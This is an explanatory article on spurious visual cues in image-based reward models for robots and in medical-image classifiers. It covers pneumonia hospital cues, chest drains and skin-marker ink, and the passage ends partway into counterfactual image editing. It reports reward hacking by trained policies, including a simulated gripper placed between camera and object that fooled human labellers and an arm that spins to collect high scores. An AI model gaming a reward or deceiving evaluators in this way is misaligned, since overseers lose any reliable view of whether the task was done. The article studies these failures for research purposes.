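# Spurious Visual Cues in Reward Models That Score Behaviour from Images

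## How a reward model scores images, and what makes a cue spurious

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. Researchers use reward models to train robots and game-playing programs on tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, and many of these models receive only camera images. Such a model can learn to respond to a feature that merely accompanied success in its example clips, such as the colour of an object, the wall behind the robot, or the score display of a video game. This is called a spurious cue. A program that trains on the model's scores may then produce the cue without completing the task.

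In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. At each moment $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here a camera image, and responds with an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of a robot arm. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. The agent also receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In some games the reward is easy to define because it can be the game's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and where a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but does not do what people wanted.

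A reward model fills that gap. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write it as

$$R_\theta(o_{1:T};\, c) \rightarrow r_{1:T}$$

where $o_1$ to $o_T$ are the images of one attempt from the first frame to the last, $c$ is the task description (usually a sentence such as "put the cup on the plate"), $r_1$ to $r_T$ are the scores, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. Some models return one score for the whole clip instead of one per frame. Training the policy then means looking for policy parameters $\phi$ that make the expected score as large as possible:

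$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T};\, c)\big]$$

The average is over the image sequences that the policy produces. The formula accounts for whether the cup is really on the plate only through the score.

### The kinds of reward model and their labels

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 reward models for robots by what each one predicts, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. For spurious cues, where the labels come from matters at least as much, because the labels determine which differences between clips the model learns to detect. Anything the labels leave out has to come from earlier training on other data.

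A success classifier returns the probability that an attempt succeeded. It learns from attempts that are each labelled a success or a failure. A person assigns the label after watching the video or, in simulation, a program assigns it by checking the positions of the objects. *RoboJev* (2026), a publicly released success detector for robots, learned from such labels.

A discriminator is a network that learns to tell an expert's images from the agent's. Its output serves as the reward, so images that resemble the expert's score highly. The training labels record only who produced each image, not how good the behaviour was, so any visible difference between the two sets of recordings can become a cue, including differences in the room.

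Preference-trained models learn from comparisons. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked the better clip in each pair, and the model learned scores that predict those choices. Some later systems get the comparisons from another AI model instead of a person.

A progress model scores how far along the task is at each moment. The easiest way to label its training data is by elapsed time. Frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$, which assumes that later frames are closer to completion. Reward sketching takes more work, because an annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline of the video. The weakness of time-based labels is that elapsed time correlates with success in every demonstration. Liang and colleagues showed this with a control that ignored the video and output only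 the time. The usual test of progress models measures how well their scores on successful videos correlate with elapsed time. The control got a perfect 1.000 on this test and beat every real model they tried.

The newest kind is the vision-language judge. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a researcher can show it a robot's video and ask whether the task is complete. Without further training, the model needs no reward labels and relies on what it has already learned. However, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that its score is closer to a prior about what the words and pictures mean than to a calibrated measure of progress. Other developers train the judge further on robot video. RoboReward, for example, grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5, and its developers made some of their training examples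 by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot did not carry out.

Many of these labels are based on human judgment. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and describes a common pattern in which a person's verdicts become training data for a cheaper checker. According to the survey, how much is lost by replacing the person depends on how far the checker's training data are from the data it is later used on. Failed attempts are scarce in most robot data sets, so that distance is often large for failures that look much like successes.

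### What makes a cue spurious

Let $y$ be the true outcome of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $z$ be some visible feature of the clip. The feature is a spurious cue if $z$ helps predict $y$ in the training data, but changing $z$ alone, with the rest of the scene held fixed, does not change $y$. Whether a feature meets the second condition depends on the task description. For example, the colour of a cube is irrelevant to "stack a cube" but essential to "stack the red cube".

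A small example shows why training does not remove such a cue. Suppose a training set has 100 clips of a robot trying to put a cup on a plate. The robot succeeds in 50 clips, all with a blue background, and fails in the other 50, all with a grey one, perhaps because the successes and failures came from different laboratories. One possible rule, the placement rule, labels a clip "success" when the cup is on the plate. Another, the background rule, does so when the background is blue.

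| Clips | Cup on plate | Background | Placement rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training clips | yes | blue | success | success |
| 50 training clips | no | grey | failure | failure |
| 50 clips, backgrounds swapped | yes | grey | success | failure |
| 50 clips, backgrounds swapped | no | blue | failure | success |

Both rules make zero errors on the training clips and on any number of new clips from the same two laboratories, so the usual test on held-out data does not distinguish them. If the backgrounds are swapped, the placement rule is right 100 times out of 100 and the background rule is always wrong. If the backgrounds are assigned by coin toss, the background rule is right about half the time.

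Real networks seldom learn one pure rule. Write the score as $a\,p + b\,z$, where $p$ is 1 if the cup is on the plate and $z$ is 1 if the background is blue. In the training clips $p$ and $z$ are always equal, so the score is $(a+b)\,p$. A network therefore gives the same scores on these clips whether $a=1$ and $b=0$, $a=0$ and $b=1$, or both are one half. More clips of the same kind would not distinguish these networks, so the weights a network learns depend on its design and the design of its training. A few exceptions in the data help only a little. If two of the 50 failures had a blue background, the background rule would still be 98% accurate.

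A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works only while the cue and the true outcome go together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate them, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but a plain three-layer network learned location. It did very well on new images with the same layout and fell to random guessing when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. They also argue that collecting more data does not remove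 such opportunities, because large data sets have systematic biases of their own.

The change of layout is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later given. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut formally in terms of such a shift. Let $\theta^*$ be the solution with the lowest error on the training data and the shifted data together. A shortcut solution $\theta_s$ does well on the training data, but its error on the shifted data is far larger than that of $\theta^*$. The comparison with $\theta^*$ is needed because the shifted data may simply be hard. If every possible rule fails on them, poor results are no evidence of a shortcut. Swapping the backgrounds is also the simplest case of a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an image or video and holds the rest fixed to test whether the model's output changes.

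Two measures of error are common in this field. The first is the number of false positives, which are failed attempts that the reward model scores as successes. After the swap, the background rule produces 50 of them. Counting false positives requires a threshold above which a score counts as success. The second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The background rule has an AUROC of 1 on the training clips, 0.5 with random backgrounds and 0 after the swap.

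AUROC depends heavily on which failures the test contains. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot try to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and scored its attempts with Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. Robometer's AUROC was .850 for separating successes from all failures, but only .539, little better than chance, for separating them from failures in which the robot opened a different drawer. The overall AUROC is a weighted average over the types of failure, and these wrong-object failures (the right action on an object the instruction did not name) made up only about a sixth of the total. In most of the other failures, the robot did not come close to opening a drawer, and these were easy to score low.

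### Four failures that look alike

Suppose a reward model gives a high score to an attempt that leaves the cup next to the plate. At least four faults could have produced that score, and they need different repairs.

The model may have learned a shortcut. The labels were right and the images clearly show an empty plate, yet the score depends on the blue wall. Training on new clips with varied walls would address this.

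The model can also make a perception error. In this case its rule uses the right thing, the position of the cup, but the network gets that position wrong because of glare or because a white cup stands on a white cloth. Such errors depend on how hard the picture is to make out, so a sharper image or a better visual network helps, but varying the walls mostly does not.

Sometimes the images don't show what a reward model needs to judge the behaviour. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with the gripper uncertain, and that a reaching arm can block the camera's view of the object it is reaching for. A closed drawer also looks the same before and after someone puts a spoon in it, so a model that sees a single frame cannot tell how far the task has progressed. In the 1,117 videos of real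 robot attempts that Liang and colleagues annotated, more than a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence about the task. None of the 27 reward models and judges they tested had a way to report that evidence was missing. Even when the view contained no evidence about the task, most of the models that compared two frames still reported progress.

Finally, the person who supplied the labels may have been wrong. The model is trained to match the labels, including the mistaken ones, so better images or a larger network will only make it reproduce the mistakes more faithfully.

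To separate these cases, an investigator can first use the simulator or extra cameras to establish what really happened, then compare that with the label. A mismatch suggests a labelling error. If the label was right, the investigator can show a careful person only the images that the model received. If that person can't decide either, the state is hidden. If the person can, the investigator can make a counterfactual edit to the suspected cue. The score moves with the cue if the model is using a shortcut, and stays largely the same if the model made a perception error.

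The categories overlap. When contact between gripper and cup is invisible, a closing gripper may be the best evidence in the images, and even an ideal learner would use it. A hidden state can make a shortcut unavoidable until someone adds a sensor or a camera. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, separate three of the four causes in their experiments: irrelevant features that correlate with the preferences, relevant features that the model cannot observe, and noise in the preferences. Each could make the learned reward worse. They leave out perception errors, presumably because their reward models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images.

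The best-known case of a fooled labeller comes from the 2017 work of OpenAI and DeepMind on human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and a policy trained on the model's scores while the comparisons continued. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but ended up holding its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The primary account is OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017); the research paper by Christiano and colleagues does not describe the episode. OpenAI describes the policy as tricking the evaluators, and the remedy fits that description, since the developers added thick white lines to the scene to help the people comparing clips judge depth.

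The evidence suggests that the gripper's behaviour resulted from human labelling errors, though writers on reward models often cite it as if the model had learned a misleading visual pattern. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's review of such incidents, places it under inaccurate human feedback and lists poor generalisation by the reward model as a separate cause. A single camera does not show depth, and this missing information caused harm by misleading the person. In the simulated robot tasks that the paper does describe, the reward model was a small network that took numerical features of the simulation as input, and only the humans watched video. If the grasping task had the same set-up, which OpenAI did not specify, the model had no pixels from which to learn a visual shortcut. Some doubt remains because OpenAI published only an animation and a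 few sentences about the task, with no record of which clips people preferred. Training moved the policy towards behaviour that people had marked as better, and the policy had no aim of deceiving them.

### Why a shortcut costs more in a reward model

A classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the incoming data. If 5 clips in 100 show the cue without the success, it gets about 5 in 100 wrong, for as long as that proportion holds. With a reward model, the policy produces the clips, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, including clips that the reward model mistakes for successes.

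The size of the effect follows from a standard result that Luo and colleagues apply to robots. Many training methods maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy produces each attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability under the initial policy and $r(\tau)$ the score. Every attempt keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score lies above the average of the attempts it competes with. It does not have to outscore success.

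Suppose a blue mat lies beside the plate, and the reward model gives a score of 1 to a cup on either the plate or the mat and 0 to everything else. The initial policy puts the cup on the plate in 5% of attempts and on the mat in another 5%. With $1/\beta = 3$, the exponential factor for a score of 1 is about 20, and after training the plate and the mat each account for roughly 35% of attempts. Successes and false positives have both increased about sevenfold. If the mat instead scores 1.2 and training is much stronger, with $1/\beta = 20$, the policy puts the cup on the mat about 55 times as often as on the plate, and true success falls from the initial 5% to below 2%. Both cases involve reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better, but someone tracking only the success rate would miss it in the first case because true success also rose.

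A policy can learn to exploit a spurious cue only if it can produce that cue. A robot can carry a cup to a blue mat, but it cannot change the colour of the wall. If the wall is blue throughout training, a reward model that scores only the background gives every attempt the same high score, and the policy learns nothing. That is also a failure, but it is easier to notice. The dangerous cues are those the agent can control, such as which object it touches, where it holds its arm, and how long it keeps moving.

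Tien and colleagues found that a reward model can predict unseen comparisons accurately and still train a poor policy. In one task, a simulated arm had to bring its tip to a target. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons predicted unseen comparisons with 96.6% accuracy. The policy trained on its scores reached the target in only 10% of attempts, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward, and mostly folded its arm and spun. The reward model gave the spinning policy a total of about 45 and the good policy 3.4, so the failure came from the reward model and not the training algorithm. In a second task, a robot fed a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the example attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to score the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two measures agree in front of the face but differ past the mouth,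 and the model gave its highest scores to positions behind the patient's head. Training the policy on these scores caused the distribution shift by moving the policy outside the region covered by the reward model's data.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Picking the best of ten finished attempts requires only a rough ordering, and the attempts do not change in response to the score. Training a policy on the score is the most demanding use. Liang and colleagues conclude that the more strongly a reward is optimised, the more accurate it needs to be for the task.

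One partial defence is to keep collecting labels while the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Fresh comparisons help because a policy that exploits a shortcut produces the missing counterexamples, such as cups on blue mats, which people can mark as failures. They don't help if the labeller is fooled, because the same person will mislabel the new clips too.

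## Medical classifiers that read the hospital, the chest drain and the skin marking

Four studies of medical-image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2020, found spurious cues in real clinical images and measured their effect. A medical classifier works much like a success classifier for a robot, but no policy trains on its output, so these cases show what a cue does before a policy learns to exploit it. The results are historical and come from convolutional networks typical of those years.

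The cues came from where the image was taken, treatment the patient had already received, or something a person had added to the scene. A cue's origin largely determines which test can expose it. The usual held-out test, which uses new patients from the same source as the training data, did not expose the cue in any of the four cases.

### Where the picture comes from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH, 112,120 images) and Mount Sinai in New York (42,396). They kept 3,807 images from a group of hospitals in Indiana for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones, so the hospital was a cue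 for pneumonia. Part of the gap was probably real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part may have come from the labels, because the program that extracted diagnoses from Mount Sinai's written reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

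The network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure can exceed both because AUROC compares every image that shows pneumonia with every image that does not. At the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about 73% of these pairs contain a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right and ties on most of the rest. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got an AUROC of 0.861.

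The X-rays contained many cues to which hospital they came from. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. The network divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

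The held-out test could not expose the cue because its images came from the same two hospitals, with the same gap in prevalence. The AUROC was 0.815 on images from Indiana, which formed an external test set, one whose source contributed nothing to training. An external test set can expose a cue when the cue no longer predicts the outcome at the new source. Here, the ability to recognise Mount Sinai images does not help a model classify patients from Indiana.

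The pooled network scored 0.815 at Indiana, higher than the networks trained only on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756), so the results don't show that pooling the hospitals damaged the network. Pooling did clearly make the internal figure misleading. The 0.815 score is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. A drop at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different patients or different labelling rules.

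In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues separated the cue from those other causes. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
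| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The ranking at Indiana is the reverse of the ranking on the internal test. The Indiana intervals overlap, so the order of neighbouring rows there may be due to chance, but in all four unbalanced sets the internal figure was significantly higher than the external one. In the balanced set the two figures were almost equal. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital an image came from, and it suggests an easy precaution, equalising the outcome rate across sources before training.

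Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

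*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes an early remedy, a classifier trained to ignore whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. It did better than a standard network at outside hospitals. The method works only if someone names the cue beforehand, and nobody at Mount Sinai had thought of inverted colours as a possible cue.

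Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested many possible cues at once. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them with a fracture, along with records about the patient and how the hospital had handled the case. Their image model predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.78. Models could also predict all 19 other recorded variables from the X-rays better than chance, including the scanner model (1.00), the scanner's maker (0.98) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). The records of how the hospital had handled the case predicted fracture on their own with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

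To test how much the image model relied on these circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues changed which images were in the test set. They paired each of the 207 test images showing a fracture with a fracture-free image from a patient who was as similar as possible. If images with and without fractures are equally likely to come from a given scanner, recognising the scanner no longer helps, and any remaining accuracy has to come from something else. With randomly chosen comparison images, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex, a common precaution, barely changed it (0.76), so a developer who matched only on those would not have noticed the problem. Matching also on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital-process variables lowered it to 0.52, which is about chance.

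The study's image model was weak. It shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers chosen to capture the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. Such a summary keeps information about the scanner and may well discard a thin fracture line. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on an existing hip-fracture network from Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after. That network cropped each image to the hip joint, kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and was trained on about twice as many images, with a fracture rate of 12%. The Adelaide records listed fewer circumstances to match on, which made the test easier. Even so, the result counts against any claim that networks of this period always relied on the cue rather than the disease.

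### What treatment the patient has already had

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is clearly visible on later X-rays of the same patient, which are still labelled "pneumothorax", so a network can score well by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

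*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a publicly available network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without and 0.87 overall. (If all three calculations had used the same images without pneumothorax for comparison, the overall figure would be the weighted average, about 0.91, so they probably did not.) At a threshold that correctly cleared half of the images without pneumothorax, the network detected 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without.

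The paper calls the problem hidden stratification. A single label covers several visually different groups that nobody has labelled separately, and the overall score mostly reflects the largest. Here the smaller group mattered more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a patient with a drain is already in care. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the failure because the held-out images contained the same large share of treated patients.

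An external test set would have been little better, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains and the same cue would appear in their images. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model relying on common medical practice might generalise well and still be of little clinical use. To expose such a cue, someone has to divide the test set into the right groups, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, which is slow and misses any group they did not think of. An auditor can search the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did here. A program can also cluster the images by the network's internal features and look for clusters with many errors. This last method found nothing useful on a set of bone X-rays, but it worked rather well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothoraces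 in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

A gap between two groups does not prove that the drain caused it. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, so some of the gap could be perception error that a sharper image would fix. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that this may have exaggerated the difference. The gap is not inevitable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) ran this kind of test on a commercial chest X-ray network, with the presence of a drain among the groups. The network's AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and performance did not fall meaningfully below the overall level in any group, with 0.05 as the margin.

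### What someone added to the picture

Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before they photograph it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without pen marks. Only the ink changed, so this was a counterfactual edit made on the patient's skin.

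The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles (its specificity) without ink and 45.8% with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of one melanoma. When the researchers cropped the marked photographs closely around the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, with three false alarms. This was higher than the 84.1% for uncropped photographs without ink, so something else around the lesions may also have been raising the scores.

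AUROC alone would have made the damage look much smaller. It fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas together and mostly preserved their ranking. The damage appeared at the fixed threshold that a clinic uses to decide which patients to call back. If only some of the photographs had carried ink, as in everyday practice, the ranking would probably have been worse, since marked moles would have scored higher than unmarked melanomas.

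Held-out accuracy probably gave no warning because doctors mark the lesions that worry them. Ink would then be more common around melanomas both in the image archive and in any test set drawn from it. Winkler and colleagues suggest this explanation for the training images, but their experiment establishes only the effect of the ink, not how the classifier acquired it. In a later experiment, Winkler, Sies and Fink superimposed scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, on skin images. Four of the bar designs cut specificity to between 0 and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every harmless mole a melanoma. The advice from both studies is to keep such additions out of the picture, which is easier than removing the traces of a hospital because people add them deliberately.

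### Whether current models still rely on such cues

The performance of recent models can still depend on whether an image shows a chest drain. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) used small pneumothoraces to evaluate foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images for reuse in other tasks. In one test, the researchers froze each model and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Most models did well on images with a chest drain, but none did better than random guessing on images without one.

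The same study addresses the question that the 2020 result left open, which is whether cases with a tube are just easier to see. Models were no better at outlining the collapsed area in images with a tube, although they should have been if those cases were easier to see. The best conventionally trained network, after full training on the task, reached an overlap score (Dice, where 1 is a perfect outline) of 0.248 on cases with a tube and 0.308 on cases without. A model that detects a pneumothorax reliably only when a tube is present, and cannot outline it well even then, is probably responding to the tube.

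*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reviews earlier work in which other groups found the same pattern with drains in CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, and in several models that learn by matching images to text and receive no training on the specific task. Cues other than drains can also mislead models. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that adding one disease to an X-ray raised four current models' scores for unrelated diseases.

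Checking for the drain remains difficult because the large public data sets do not record it. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector for the NIH images, which was 97.1% accurate on its test set. For CheXpert, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of just 60 images, and discarded every image on which the detector was unsure. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this as a general obstacle, because most methods for protecting the worst-served group assume that the group's images are already known.

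Pathology models, which examine stained slices of tissue, also pick up hospital identity. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models and found that their features identified the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in this test, the centre could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models. Biology outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reviews a later evaluation of 20 models, which gave robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for the centre still left a loss of accuracy across centres.

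The 93 to 99% figure shows only that the models carry information about the hospital, which they could do without using it. The errors of classifiers built on these models are stronger evidence of use, because when they mistook one cancer for another, they tended to confuse it with images of the wrong cancer from the same centre. To address this, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten such models and checks them on tissue from 34 centres.

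Recent evidence on skin images concerns the data more than the models. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists ink, rulers, hair and dark circular borders among the defects still present in ISIC 2019, a widely used collection. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that a ruler recurs in the upper right corner of images in another collection, HAM10000, and that a standard method for showing which pixels influence a classifier consistently highlights the ruler. It also cites an earlier finding that skin classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the images.

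### How far the lesson carries over to reward models

The same problem could affect reward models because robot recordings, like X-rays, come from a limited number of places, each with its own cameras, furniture and success rate. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally many clips, and the robot succeeds in 80% of the clips from one and 20% of those from the other. A reward model that recognises only the laboratory would then have an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out clips, for the same reason that recognising only the hospital gave 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays.

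A chest drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, and successful robot demonstrations also have consequences, such as the arm returning to its resting position or the operator ending the recording. A reward model could plausibly use these as cues for success, as the medical classifiers used the drain. In both fields, overall scores can hide the resulting failures, as Robometer's did for attempts on the wrong drawer.

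The main argument against applying the medical results directly to reward models is that a medical classifier does not change the next image it receives. Its scores do not affect which patients have chest drains, whereas a policy learns to produce the rewarded cues that it can control. A robot can easily learn to return its arm to rest without finishing the task. It cannot move to another laboratory, so a location cue like the hospital matters mostly when the reward model ranks recordings from several places, for instance to select training data. The medical figures therefore probably understate the harm from cues like the resting arm and overstate the harm from the background.

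Unlike an X-ray, robot video also records motion. A clip may show the cup leaving the table and coming to rest on the plate, which is direct evidence of the outcome. But motion helps only if the model uses it, and video also adds spurious cues, such as the length of the clip.

A larger difference is that a reward model also receives a written instruction. A pneumonia classifier has one fixed task, so anything that accompanies pneumonia can help it predict the label. If a reward model's training data include the same scene with different instructions, and the right answer changes with the instruction, then no rule based on the scene alone can fit the labels. Such a rule can fit them if each scene comes with only one instruction, as would happen if every laboratory recorded its own task.

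Finally, robot researchers can test for a cue far more freely than medical researchers can, because they can repaint the wall or swap the cup and run the attempt again. Dermatologists could draw on healthy skin next to a mole, but a radiologist can't put a chest drain into a healthy volunteer to see whether a classifier's score changes. For most medical cues, researchers can only change the image.

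## Editing medical images to find out what a classifier relies on

Erasing the chest drain from an X-ray can show whether the drain itself affects a classifier's score. The patient, scanner and disease stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. Comparing patients with and without drains cannot isolate the drain's effect in this way. The earliest study below pasted patches from one X-ray into another. Later studies used image generators to redraw the picture, and researchers have since edited robot video in a similar way.

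### From a suspected cue to a number

The researcher must first name a suspected cue, such as the drain, and then make a copy of each test image that differs only in that cue, removing it where it is present or adding it where it is absent. A copy is usable only if the cue has changed, the signs of disease are as they were, and the picture looks real. It must look real because a network's response to an image unlike any in its training data is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Radiologists can check these conditions by eye, or separate classifiers can check them automatically. The classifier under test then scores both versions of every image.

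Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, summarise the differences with two averages. Let $f(x_i)$ be the classifier's output for image $i$, between 0 and 1, and $f(x_i^c)$ its output for the edited copy. Over $N$ images,

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\big|, \qquad \text{MD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\big)$$

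The mean absolute difference (MAD) counts every change, whichever way the score moved. In the mean difference (MD), rises and falls cancel, so it gives the direction of the effect. It needs a separate calculation for images that lost the cue and images that gained it, because a shortcut pushes the two in opposite directions. Clinics act on verdicts, so a third useful measure is the share of images on which the verdict flips:

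$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i^c)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the verdict at a fixed threshold, and the bracket counts 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree.

Suppose that erasing the drain from four X-rays changes the scores from 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The MAD is 0.20, and the MD is lower, at 0.15, because one score rose. With a threshold of 0.5, only the third verdict flips, so the flip rate is 25%. A model can therefore rely heavily on a cue and still have a low flip rate if most of its scores lie far from the threshold.

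Almost any alteration disturbs a network a little, so the measured change needs a comparison. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the suspected cue and recorded how far each swap moved the output. If $r$ of $n$ random swaps move it further than the edit of the cue does, the estimated probability that an arbitrary edit would have so large an effect is

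$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

With 1,000 random swaps, the smallest possible value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

### Side markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. This is the most extreme form of the hospital problem, because any difference between the sources separates the classes perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a training set, using a repository of 408 positive images gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative images from the NIH collection. They built a second set of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from two Spanish collections that covered the same region.

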